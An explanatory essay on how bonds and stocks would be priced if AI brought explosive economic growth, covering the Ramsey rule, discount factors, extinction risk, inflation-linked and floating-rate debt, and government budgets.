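# Stocks and fixed-payment bonds under explosive economic growth

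## What stocks and bonds promise, and what explosive growth would mean

Stocks and bonds are the two most common claims on future income. People who expect artificial intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously tend to favour stocks, because a bond's fixed payments would be tiny compared with the new economy. Critics usually reply that shareholders could lose everything in an upheaval that large.

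Some investors already act on the case against bonds. In the 2023 forum dialogue *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, one investor plans for a gradual arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do). This investor holds individual stocks and options that pay off if share indices rise, and is "short long dated bonds", meaning a bet that their prices will fall. By the same reasoning, a person who expects explosive growth would much rather borrow at a fixed rate for thirty years than lend at one. This advice conflates what a bond pays with what it would sell for, and much of the dispute depends on the difference.

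### Bonds

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower promises to pay set amounts on set dates. Usually these are regular interest payments, called coupons, followed by the face value of the loan on a final date, called the maturity. A zero-coupon bond has a single payment, at maturity. US government bonds are called Treasuries.

A bond's promised payments stay the same for its life, so its price moves when market conditions change. Its yield is the yearly return that the price implies if the borrower makes every payment. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a guide from the US securities regulator, gives the example of a ten-year Treasury with a face value of $1,000 and a 3% coupon. A year after it goes on sale at $1,000, new Treasuries offer 4%. Nobody will now pay $1,000 for $30 a year when the same money buys $40 a year elsewhere, so the old bond sells for about $925, which brings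 its yield to 4% too. If market rates had dropped to 2% instead, it would have sold for about $1,082.

Longer bonds move further, and zero-coupon bonds show why most cleanly. The price of $1,000 due in T years, at a yearly yield y, is 1,000 / (1 + y)^T. Raise the yield from 3% to 4% and a payment due in one year drops from $971 to $962, a loss of 1%. A payment due in ten years drops from $744 to $676, or 9%. One due in thirty years goes from $412 to $308, a loss of a quarter, because the extra percentage point compounds thirty times. Investors call this sensitivity to interest rates the bond's duration, which, as FINRA's *Brush Up on Bonds* warns, is not the same thing as its maturity. (Between two bonds of equal maturity, the one with the smaller coupons is the more sensitive, since more of its money comes late.)

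Most bonds are nominal, meaning they pay a fixed number of dollars regardless of inflation. Inflation-linked bonds pay more dollars as consumer prices rise, so each payment keeps its purchasing power. The US government has issued them since 1997 as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). The TIPS yield is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

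TIPS protect their holders against inflation but do not give them a share of economic growth. The dollar payment doubles if prices double, but it does not change if the economy doubles in size while prices stay the same. For the argument about AI, TIPS are therefore fixed-payment bonds, with the payment fixed in goods instead of dollars.

### Stocks

A share of stock is a claim on the income a company has left after paying everyone else it owes, so economists call it a residual claim. Shareholders receive that income mainly as dividends, which the company pays when its directors choose to. Dividends have no set amount, and stock has no maturity date.

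Shareholders take most of a company's gains and losses because its lenders are owed a fixed amount. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million, spends $70 million on wages, supplies and taxes, and owes its lenders $10 million in interest. That leaves $20 million for shareholders. If sales and running costs both double, the lenders still get $10 million and the shareholders get $50 million. If both halve, the lenders still get $10 million and the shareholders get $5 million.

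Stocks are not guaranteed to keep pace with the economy. A company may lose customers to a rival, or its workers or suppliers may capture the gains. A share in an existing company also gives its owner no part of one founded five years from now.

The price of a stock is what investors will pay now for all of its future dividends. As Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out in a forum post on AI and interest rates, investors discount those dividends with the same real interest rates that set bond prices. Good news about growth can therefore raise a stock's price by increasing expected dividends, and at the same time lower it by raising the interest rates used to discount them.

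### Explosive growth

Growth is usually called explosive when gross world product, the total output of all countries, rises by more than 30% a year. This threshold comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use the same figure as their benchmark for transformative AI that serves human aims, where "transformative" means changing living standards at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They treat 30% as a rough approximation, which seems right, since nobody has observed a world economy growing nearly that fast.

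World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and output per person in the richest countries by about 2%. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in a little over two and a half years.

Growth is super-exponential when the yearly percentage rate keeps rising, whatever its level. Growth that rises from 1% to 2% to 3% a year is super-exponential, though far too slow to be explosive. Explosive growth at a steady 30% a year is not super-exponential. Over the very long run, world growth looks super-exponential. In the data that Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The second tenfold increase took much less time than the first, and a simple curve through the data has output heading to infinity by 2047. Davidson does not take that as a forecast, and points out that the richest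 economies have grown at a roughly constant 2% a year over the past 150 years. The argument for a return to acceleration starts from a feedback loop in which more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that could replace researchers and workers might restore it, since more output would then buy more AI.

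The table shows what share of the economy's yearly output a fixed payment would represent as the economy grows, assuming prices stay constant. The payment equals 1% of current yearly output.

| Years from now | Size of economy at 2% growth (today = 1) | Payment as share of output | Size of economy at 30% growth (today = 1) | Payment as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.82% | 14 | 0.073% |
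| 20 | 1.5 | 0.67% | 190 | 0.0053% |
| 30 | 1.8 | 0.55% | 2,620 | 0.0004% |

A fixed payment's share of output falls to two thirds of its starting level after twenty years of ordinary growth, and to about 1/190 of that level after twenty years of 30% annual growth.

A more gradual acceleration would affect bonds of different lengths very differently. If growth rose in equal yearly steps from 2% to 30% over two decades, the economy would be a little over twice its present size after ten years and about 18 times after twenty. A payment due in year ten would keep 44% of its original share of the economy, and one due in year twenty about 5%.

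### Two ways for a bond to lose value

"Bonds would lose their value" can mean that their market price falls today, so an investor who has to sell next month takes a loss in dollars. It can also mean, as the table shows, that the borrower pays in full and the money buys the same goods it was always going to buy, but those goods make up a much smaller share of world output.

Either can happen without the other. Suppose investors ignore AI, and explosive growth then arrives as a complete surprise in the year a twenty-year inflation-linked bond matures. The bond's price never fell because of AI, and it has little time left to fall. The holder collects the promised purchasing power, but this is already a smaller share of output than it would have been without the boom. Or suppose investors become convinced that a boom is coming, the prices of long bonds fall sharply, and the boom never comes.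 An owner who sold at the low price has lost money, while one who held the bond to maturity receives everything it promised. A government guarantee covers a bond's payments but not the price its owner can get by selling early, and the SEC warns investors against the common belief that a government-backed bond cannot lose value.

How much the shrinking share matters depends on what the holder wants the money for. A retired person who wants food, heating and medicine can buy as much with an inflation-linked payment in a giant economy as in a small one, and some of these things may be cheaper. But someone who wants a house in a particular city, or a say in how society runs, is competing with people whose incomes may have risen a hundredfold.

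(Both of these differ again from a third possibility, that inflation or default leaves the holder with fewer goods than the bond seemed to promise.)

### What a dollar is worth in a rich future

The two losses are connected, though, by what investors expect. If buyers foresee the boom, they will pay less today for a payment that arrives in the middle of it, even if nothing goes wrong with the bond. They expect to be rich by then, and another $1,000 does little for a rich person. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues write that people who expect to be "wildly rich next year" have little reason to save now, while they are still comparatively poor.

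Economists express this with the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. "Stochastic" means that the factor depends on how the future turns out. The factor is high in states where investors are poor and low where they are rich.

Suppose that in twenty years an investor's consumption will be either the same as today (the ordinary state) or ten times as high (the boom, which about nine years of 30% growth would produce). Suppose also that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the investor's consumption, so it is worth a tenth as much in the boom. If we also ignore impatience, the discount factor is 1 in the ordinary state and 0.1 in the boom. An asset's price is the sum of its payments in the two states, each multiplied by that state's discount factor and probability.

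A zero-coupon bond that pays $1 in either state is worth $1 if the boom is impossible. If the boom has an even chance, the bond is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 cents. Its price nearly halves even though it is certain to pay in full. With the same even chance, a stock that pays $1 in the ordinary state and $10 in the boom is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10, or $1. The stock pays ten times as much in the boom, but each dollar is worth a tenth as much there, so the prospect of a boom does not raise its price.

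That cancellation occurs because the example sets γ at 1. Economists call γ risk aversion, and it measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With γ at 2, a dollar in the boom is worth a hundredth of a dollar today, and the stock's price also falls, to 55 cents.

The calculation also depends on the investor's own consumption, which can differ from the economy's output, so the case against bonds assumes that the people buying them will share in the growth. If the boom leaves an investor with half their present consumption, the discount factor in the boom is 2 (with γ again equal to 1), and a bond that pays $1 whether or not the boom happens is worth $1.50.

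### Whether it will happen

Economists and people in the AI industry disagree widely about this. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports published forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to yearly growth over the next decade. Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 to be plausible but far from certain. Most economists expect much less, at least soon. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of about 2.5% a year. Even assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast only 3.5%. The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to an economy than about how fast AI would improve.

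Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way but still call growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They say standard growth theory allows it only if several conditions hold together, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on the things that get automated. They also recommend thinking about the level of output before its growth rate. Doubling output in fifteen years takes only 4.7% growth a year, while 30% a year would multiply it about fifty times. In the scenario that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) label extreme in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, half the explosive threshold. They attach no probability to that scenario.

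Asset prices can respond long before anyone knows whether explosive growth will happen, since investors only have to assign it some probability. The size of that probability matters a lot. In the two-state example with γ at 1, a 10% chance of the boom lowers the bond's price from $1 to 91 cents, which over twenty years adds about half a percentage point to its yearly yield. A bigger boom would hardly lower the price further. Even if the investor ended up a million times richer, the bond would still be worth 90 cents, because there is a 90% chance that the boom never comes and the bond keeps its full value.

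## How expected growth lowers the price of fixed payments

The discount factors in the two-state example came from comparing an investor's consumption today with their consumption in twenty years. The same comparison between one year and the next gives an interest rate.

### A saver's choice between now and later

A saver consumes C₀ this year and expects to consume C₁ next year. If they give up one unit of consumption now and lend it at a real interest rate r, they get back 1 + r units next year.

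A saver who sets aside an extra unit gives up what it is worth to them this year. Economists usually write this worth as C^−γ, where γ is the saver's risk aversion, as in the two-state example. In return, the saver gets 1 + r units next year, each worth C₁^−γ then. People are a little impatient and discount next year's enjoyment at some rate ρ, so today those units are worth (1 + r) × C₁^−γ / (1 + ρ).

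If the benefit were larger than the cost, the saver would lend more. If it were smaller, they would lend less, or borrow. But everyone can't borrow at once, because every loan needs a lender, so when most people want to borrow, the interest rate rises until they stop wanting to. It settles where cost and benefit are equal:

C₀^−γ = (1 + r) × C₁^−γ / (1 + ρ)

If consumption grows at a rate g, then C₁ = (1 + g) × C₀, and the condition becomes

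1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

For small rates this is very close to

r = ρ + γg

which economists call the Ramsey rule. (It holds exactly if interest and growth compound continuously instead of once a year.) With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this calculation in their forum post, and observe that real rates in their data never went above 5%.

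The interest rate is sensitive to γ, which in this formula also measures how reluctant people are to consume much more in one year than in another. Its inverse, 1/γ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. More elaborate models separate this reluctance from risk aversion, and in those models growth affects interest rates through the elasticity. Economists usually set the elasticity somewhere between 0.2 and 2, according to Chow and colleagues, so γ could be anything from 0.5 to 5. If 30% growth were certain, the real interest rate would then be between 16% and 151%. Even the bottom of that range is very high, so the argument doesn't depend much on the exact value of γ.

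In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin adds that companies expecting high returns also borrow heavily to build data centres, which pushes interest rates up while people save less.

Officials at the US Federal Reserve disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) recount the dispute in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the rate, because firms will want more capital and households expecting better wages will save less. Stephen Miran, when he was a governor, and Kevin Warsh, the current chair, have argued that AI will hold down costs and expand capacity, so the Fed can keep real rates lower without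 overheating the economy. Their argument is mostly about inflation, and it does not explain why people who expected to be several times richer would keep lending for thirty years at low real rates.

### Extinction

Now suppose that each year there is a probability δ that everyone dies before the borrower can repay. The saver gets the benefit only if people survive, so it shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ, and the rule becomes, approximately,

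r = ρ + δ + γg

A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real interest rate, because savers want compensation for the chance that they will never get to spend the money.

Expecting a boom and expecting extinction both lower bond prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) combines the two in a single term. Its model has a date after which investments no longer matter to anyone, either because humanity is extinct or because people already have everything they could want. A bond's price depends on the chance that this date comes before the payment, whatever the reason. In the forum post's model, which gives transformative AI some probability of arriving each year, increasing the chance that it kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A high yield could therefore mean that investors expect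 a boom or that they expect to die, and one could not tell which from the yield alone.

The prospect of a catastrophe that leaves survivors poor, however, raises bond prices today and lowers yields, because they would value a safe payment very highly.

### Uncertainty about growth

The same reasoning applies to ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a saver with γ at 1 has an even chance of ending up twice as rich or half as rich. Their consumption rises by 25% on average. But an extra dollar would be worth half as much to them as it is today if they end up richer and twice as much if they end up poorer, which averages 1.25 times its value today. They will therefore pay 25% more for a safe payment than if their consumption were certain to stay the same. Economists call this desire to save more because of uncertainty, even when expecting to be richer, precautionary saving.

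If growth follows a lognormal distribution (roughly, a bell curve for the logarithm of consumption), the Ramsey rule gains a third term:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ² × Var

where Var is the variance of growth. For ordinary fluctuations the term is tiny. If growth varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it takes 0.02 points off the rate at γ = 1. With a standard deviation of 20 points it takes off 2 points at γ = 1 and 8 points at γ = 2.

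As Chow and colleagues point out, news that makes people richer in some futures and poorer in none must raise the real rate, however uncertain the gains are. The precautionary effect can therefore outweigh the effect of expected growth only if AI might leave some savers worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Uncertainty about the permanent growth rate lowers long-term bond yields more than short-term ones, because an error in the growth rate compounds. In the formula that Andrews and Farboodi derive, the effect on the yield is proportional to the time until payment. At γ = 1, uncertainty with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points lowers a ten-year yield by about 0.5 points and a thirty-year yield by about 1.4 points. At γ = 2, the reductions are four times as large.

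### A thirty-year bond

Without uncertainty and with continuous compounding, the price of a zero-coupon bond that pays $1 in T years is e^(−rT). If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth stays at 2%, r is 3% throughout, and the price of a thirty-year bond is e^(−0.9), or about $0.41.

If investors know that growth will jump to 30% in year ten and stay there, r is 3% for ten years and 31% for the next twenty. The exponent is 0.03 × 10 + 0.31 × 20 = 6.5, and the price is e^−6.5, or about 0.0015. The bond has lost more than 99% of its value and yields nearly 22% a year, although it will pay the full dollar. (With growth and interest compounding once a year, as in the earlier table of the economy's size, the price would be about 0.003. The difference does not affect the argument.)

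In this example, a bond that matures in year ten sells for 0.74 with or without the boom, because its owner gets the money before the boom makes anyone richer.

### What probability does to the yield

Nobody knows that a boom will start in year ten, however. If investors think it has a probability p, the bond's price is an average:

price = p × (price if the boom comes) + (1 − p) × (price if it does not)

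The boom price cannot be negative, so the average can never fall below (1 − p) times the no-boom price. This puts a ceiling on the yield. With continuous compounding, a probability p of a boom or of extinction before the bond matures can add at most

ln(1 / (1 − p)) / T

to its yearly yield. For a 50% chance within thirty years this is 0.693 / 30, or about 2.3 percentage points.

| Chance of a boom or extinction before the bond matures | Most it can add to a 10-year yield (percentage points) | Most it can add to a 30-year yield (percentage points) |
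|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |
| 98% | 39.1 | 13.0 |

Yields would rise to 31% if investors were certain of explosive growth. People who say that yields would soar if investors took explosive growth seriously are usually thinking of this case. But investors can take it seriously without being certain, and a 50% chance of the most extreme outcome imaginable would raise a thirty-year yield only from 3% to 5.3%.

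The figures in the forum post are below this ceiling. Chow and colleagues found that a published forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gives transformative AI a little over a 60% chance of arriving within thirty years, raised the 30-year real rate by about three points. A 20% chance by 2043 raised it by 1.1 points, and a 10% chance by half a point. Their largest rise, 13 points, assumes a 50% chance within five years and the same yearly chance afterwards, which amounts to a probability of about 98% over thirty years.

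An extra 2.3 points of yield would be hard to attribute to a possible boom, because yields also rise for other reasons. The 30-year US real yield went from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022. According to the forum post, the causes were inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, and AI was an unlikely cause. Many estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one point since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch could not explain this by news about AI. A smaller rise in growth could also have a similar effect. If investors were certain that growth would rise to 5% in year ten and stay there, the thirty-year bond would sell for 0.22 and yield 5%, almost the same as with even odds of 30% growth.

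So long-term yields are decent evidence against near-certainty of a boom, but poor evidence about lower probabilities. Shorter bonds are more informative about the near future, as the table's middle column indicates. If investors gave even odds to a boom or extinction within a few years, ten-year yields could hardly stay where they were unless something else was pulling them down. Halperin takes roughly this view in the interview, saying that interest rates can rule out 30% growth arriving soon, but that inferring even 5% growth from them "would be hard".

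The risk of a disaster might well be pulling yields down. An extra dollar's value can fall no lower than zero in a boom, but it can rise without limit in a collapse. Suppose investors see a 50% chance of a boom, a 45% chance of ordinary growth, and a 5% chance of a disaster that leaves their consumption at a tenth of the ordinary level. At γ = 1, a dollar in the disaster is worth ten times as much as under ordinary growth. The bond's price is therefore 0.45 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.95 times the no-boom price, plus almost nothing from the boom. The 30-year yield rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. In principle, then, low yields are compatible with a very high probability of explosive growth. In the forum post's milder test, a 20% chance that growth stops altogether by 2053 cut the three-point rise to 2.1 points. That test did not include a fall in consumption.

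Even a rise of 2.3 points cuts the bond's price from 41 cents to about 20. If the boom is then confirmed, the bondholder loses nearly all of the remaining value.

### Growth and real rates in the data

Economists have had trouble finding evidence for the Ramsey rule in the data, partly because the real interest rate on an ordinary bond depends on the inflation that investors expected when they bought it, which nobody observes directly.

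In a 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues avoided the problem by using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are already real. They compared yields in the United States (since 1999), Britain (since 1985), Australia (since 1995) and Canada (since 1991) with growth over the next ten years, and for the US and Britain also over fifteen and twenty. Higher real yields generally preceded faster growth. Applying this correlation to the 10-year US real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would imply growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, though they say this takes the correlation "far too seriously". The periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points.

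Chow and colleagues' better evidence comes from surveys. Consensus Economics, a firm that polls professional forecasters, has collected ten-year forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries over about thirty years. To measure real yields, Chow and colleagues used the yields on inflation-linked bonds where a country had them. For the larger sample, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based largely on the price of insurance against default. Then they checked whether real yields rose when forecasters became more optimistic about growth.

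An extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a ten-year real yield 0.2 to 1 percentage point higher, depending on the sample and on whether changes were measured between surveys, over two years or over five. The average was 0.53. Under the Ramsey rule, this average is an estimate of γ if nothing else was moving yields and growth forecasts at the same time.

That estimate implies that if 30% growth were certain, the real interest rate would be about 17%, instead of 31%. But this is a very long extrapolation. To limit noise, the estimate excludes every case in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, and the jump from 2% to 30% is 56 times that limit. Changes in expected growth also accounted for a tenth or less of the variation in real yields in each of these comparisons.

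This evidence does not establish that optimism about growth causes yields to rise. The draft describes a planned test that would help, using new patents as a source of shocks to expected growth, but it contains no results. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version retains the main finding that medium-term real rates are associated with both expected and realised growth.

Several other groups of economists have found a weak or negative link between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi list Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Borio and colleagues (2017), Lunsford and West (2019), and Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024), whose data go back to 1311. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the difference to the fact that those economists used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both.

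Chow and colleagues think that these choices matter a great deal. Borio's and Lunsford's groups estimated expected inflation by projecting past inflation forward, which can be very inaccurate when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, for example, such a projection would have forecast US inflation of 3.7%, the rate over the previous year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point is larger than most of the changes in real rates that researchers are trying to explain. Very old bonds also have the problem of default risk. An earlier study by Schmelzing shows real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt that governments would repay them.

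Data on short-term rates also combine two relationships with opposite signs. Long-term rates should rise when people expect decades of faster growth, but growth slows for a year or two when a central bank raises rates to fight inflation. Short-term rate data will reflect a lot of this slowdown, which can hide the effect of expected growth even if that effect is real.

These are good criticisms, and they make the positive estimates more credible than the negative ones for pricing a thirty-year bond. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades. In that time, populations aged and retirements lengthened in many countries, and both changes could have pulled growth and interest rates down together. The long historical studies cover much more time, but their measurements are poor. No dataset on either side includes an economy that had a modern bond market and grew at anything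 like 30% a year.

### Saving before a catastrophe

The claim that extinction risk raises interest rates seems to require people to spend more when they think extinction is more likely. Many people's instinct is to keep saving. Their savings won't matter if the world ends, so they may as well plan for the case in which it doesn't.

This instinct is half right. Savings matter only if people survive, but money spent today is enjoyed whether or not they do, which favours spending more now. Suppose someone has $5 million to last fifty years, earns no interest, is not impatient and has γ at 1. They would spend $100,000 a year. If they learn that there is an even chance of extinction in five years, their best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and, if the world is still there, $91,000 a year after that. Switching to this plan benefits them only as much as a 3% raise would.

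The effect on interest rates is much larger than the effect on any one person's welfare. An economy cannot raise everyone's consumption by 82% at once, so the five-year real rate would have to rise by about 14 percentage points to persuade people to keep spending $100,000 a year. But if the gain from adjusting is so small, many households won't bother, especially given the cost of borrowing.

Chow and colleagues respond to a related worry by arguing that interest rates can still respond when consumers are short-sighted, provided that financial markets are forward-looking. This argument is stronger for a boom than for extinction. A trader who bets against bonds because they expect a boom profits when other investors catch on, but one who expects extinction profits only if others become alarmed before it happens. If they never do, the trade loses money to interest until extinction.

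There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who learned that they were likely to live longer than they had thought invested more in crops and livestock. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The forum post also cites a few papers in which people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less. The education results are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who skips college might put the money into something their family could inherit. Individual deaths are also an imperfect guide to extinction, which would leave no family to inherit it.

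Overall, the case that growth would raise real rates looks stronger than the case that extinction risk would.

### Growth made of new and better goods

The Ramsey rule assumes that the more people consume, the less they value an extra dollar. That is plausible if growth means more of the same things. In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Decker objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Some growth gives people more of what they already buy, and some improves the goods themselves. Television sets, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. Decker argues that if goods improved enormously while their prices stayed the same, a dollar would buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, so falling interest rates might be a sign of AGI.

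Whether this follows depends on γ. Suppose the quality of everything doubles while prices and spending stay the same. Each dollar buys twice as much, but its owner also consumes twice as much and so values each addition less. At γ = 1 these effects cancel, and a future dollar is worth what it was before. Above 1, better quality makes an extra dollar worth less, and interest rates rise. Decker's conclusion holds only if γ is below 1 and official statistics miss the improvement. If statisticians count better quality as a fall in prices, an inflation-linked bond pays fewer dollars, measured growth is higher, and the ordinary rule applies.

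So this version of the objection is narrower than it first appears. It still matters, because the survey data give an average estimate of 0.53 for γ, which is below 1. If γ were that low, ten percentage points of yearly quality improvement that statisticians missed would lower the real interest rate by nearly five percentage points.

Entirely new goods are a harder problem because a steady supply of them can keep extra spending valuable forever, even as consumption grows without limit. The economist Philip Trammell shows this in work that Chow and colleagues discuss. A very rich person in 1800 could buy another carriage, but could not buy an antibiotic at any price. If AI produces expensive treatments that add decades of healthy life, people in 2050 might have a better use for an extra dollar than anyone has today, even though they are far richer. The real interest rate then need not rise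 with growth, and a fixed payment would keep its value. Chow and colleagues accept this, and say only that the risk of extinction would still push rates up.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this argument. Explosive growth would presumably bring many new goods, as the industrial revolution did. But they would have to arrive quickly enough, and be expensive enough, to keep people short of money while their incomes doubled every two and a half years. That seems unlikely to hold for everything people buy, though it needs to hold only for whatever they would buy with an extra dollar.

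Competition over status would have a similar effect. If people care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else, a boom that enriches everybody equally leaves an extra dollar just as valuable as before, and interest rates don't change. People presumably care about both their relative and absolute consumption, which would weaken the link between growth and interest rates but not eliminate it.

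The rule also depends on bond buyers' consumption, which can move differently from the economy's. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

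## Inflation, default and the government's budget

In the examples so far, the borrower delivered exactly the goods the bond promised, and only the value of those goods to their owner changed. Actual bonds vary in what they promise. Most Treasuries promise either a fixed number of dollars or fixed purchasing power, while floating-rate debt promises neither. Most company bonds promise a fixed number of dollars, but the company may fail to pay. A boom could change any of these payments, for better or worse.

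### Dollars and prices

The purchasing power of a nominal bond's payment depends on prices, and fast growth can push prices down. If output grows by 30% a year while total spending in dollars grows by 5%, prices must fall by about 19% a year, and $1,000 received after ten years buys about 8.5 times as much as it does today. The payment keeps 61% of its original share of the economy, compared with 7% if prices had stayed the same.

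The bond's market price would hardly fall either. With γ at 1, the real interest rate is about 31%, but lenders who expect deflation will accept a much lower nominal rate. That rate is about 6%, roughly the rate of impatience plus the growth rate of dollar spending. So someone sure of this kind of boom would have little reason to avoid ordinary Treasuries.

A boom with falling prices is unlikely, though, because the US Federal Reserve and many other central banks aim for inflation of about 2%. To hit that target, they would have to let dollar spending grow slightly faster than output. After ten years, $1,000 would then buy 18% less than it does today, and its share of the economy would fall to 6% of what it was. Companies might also keep the savings from lower costs as profit instead of cutting prices. The asset manager State Street treats whether they do so as the critical question for inflation.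 Prices were still rising in May 2026, when US consumer price inflation was 4.2%, according to *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a report for the German state development bank KfW.

A government that borrows in its own currency can also let inflation shrink its debts. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026) describes how this happened in the United States. From 1942 to 1951, the Federal Reserve capped the yield on long-term government bonds at 2.5% to help pay for the war. Inflation reached 14% in 1947, and bondholders lost about a third of their real wealth before the cap ended, although the government never missed a payment.

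A boom should make governments less tempted to inflate away their debt, since tax revenue rises and old debts shrink relative to the economy. The risk that they do so is probably greatest if a government borrows heavily expecting a boom that never comes.

### What an inflation index measures

Inflation-linked bonds remove this risk to the extent that their price index is accurate. Statisticians track the cost of a basket of household purchases, adjust for changes in quality where they can, and update the basket as habits change. They have trouble with new products, which have no earlier price to compare with. A cure for dementia would make people much better off, but the index would respond only if the cure entered the basket and its price then changed.

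TIPS therefore protect the standard of living that people had when they bought the bond, but not their access to goods that arrive later. If the cure is cheap, holders can buy it in addition to what they bought before. If it costs $200,000 and most people's incomes have risen tenfold, holders who live on their TIPS can still afford everything they used to buy, but perhaps not the cure.

The index is also an average. Suppose households spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on housing, and a boom halves the price of the goods and doubles the price of the housing. The index rises by 25%, and so does the TIPS payment. A holder who spends the payment only on manufactured goods can buy two and a half times as many as before, while one who spends it only on housing can buy 37.5% less.

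If prices fall, the coupons on TIPS shrink, but the US Treasury still repays at least the original face value at maturity. So a newly issued TIPS shares much of an ordinary Treasury bond's gain from falling prices. Older TIPS have less of this protection, because past inflation has raised the amount due above the original face value, and falling prices can take that increase away.

### Floating-rate debt

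The interest on floating-rate debt resets every few months to match short-term rates. If a boom raises the real rate from 3% to 31%, the real interest on a $1,000 loan rises from $30 to $310 a year. The higher payments offset the higher discount rate, so the loan's price stays close to $1,000. Investors get much the same result by buying Treasury bills, which are government debts lasting a year or less, and reinvesting the money as the bills mature.

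At 31% a year, this lender's wealth grows slightly faster than the economy. If the real rate reached only about 17%, as the survey evidence on γ suggests, the lender's share of the economy would fall to about a third of its original level after ten years of 30% growth. At a fixed 3%, it would fall to a tenth. Most of the case against bonds therefore applies to long-term lending at today's rates, and much less of it applies to lending in general.

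The lender still needs a borrower who can pay ten times as much interest. A company that had not shared in the boom could not, and even a government might struggle. Bills made up about a quarter of the Treasury debt held outside the Federal Reserve in April 2026, according to Lustig, and Bales assumes that interest on the whole debt takes about six years to catch up with market rates. US federal debt is about equal to a year's output, so at an interest rate of 31%, the interest would be nearly a third of output, far more than the government collects in tax. The government could borrow to cover this, since output would be growing by 30% a year. But it might well prefer the central bank to hold rates down, as it did in 1942, and then the return on bills would also be lower than the economy's growth rate.

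### How faster growth could make Treasuries safer

Investors demand a higher yield, called a sovereign default premium, from a government that they think may not repay in full. For a country like the United States, which can create the dollars it owes, the larger worry is usually inflation. Lustig reports that on days of major news about the US deficit between 1997 and 2022, ten-year yields rose by a total of about 4.3 percentage points, while the price of insurance against a US default did not respond systematically. Yields rose because investors expected more inflation, wanted more compensation for holding long bonds, and put less value on the safety and convenience of Treasuries. Nearly all of this sensitivity to deficit news dates from after the pandemic.

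Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that if bad news about the budget lowers bond prices, good news should raise them, and that faster growth is very good news for a budget. They make this argument in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post that summarises their paper, partly to explain why Treasury yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. In their view, Treasury holders are "long" growth, meaning that they profit if growth speeds up.

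A government repays its debt from primary surpluses, which are revenue minus non-interest spending. When the US economy grows faster, revenue rises slightly faster than output, because higher real incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending hardly responds. The cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes, depends on demographics, and Congress sets much of the rest each year. Social Security, the public pension, ties a person's first payment to wages but raises later payments only with inflation. An extra 1% of output adds only 0.25% to Social Security spending over ten years, but 0.81% by year thirty, as new pensioners replace old ones.

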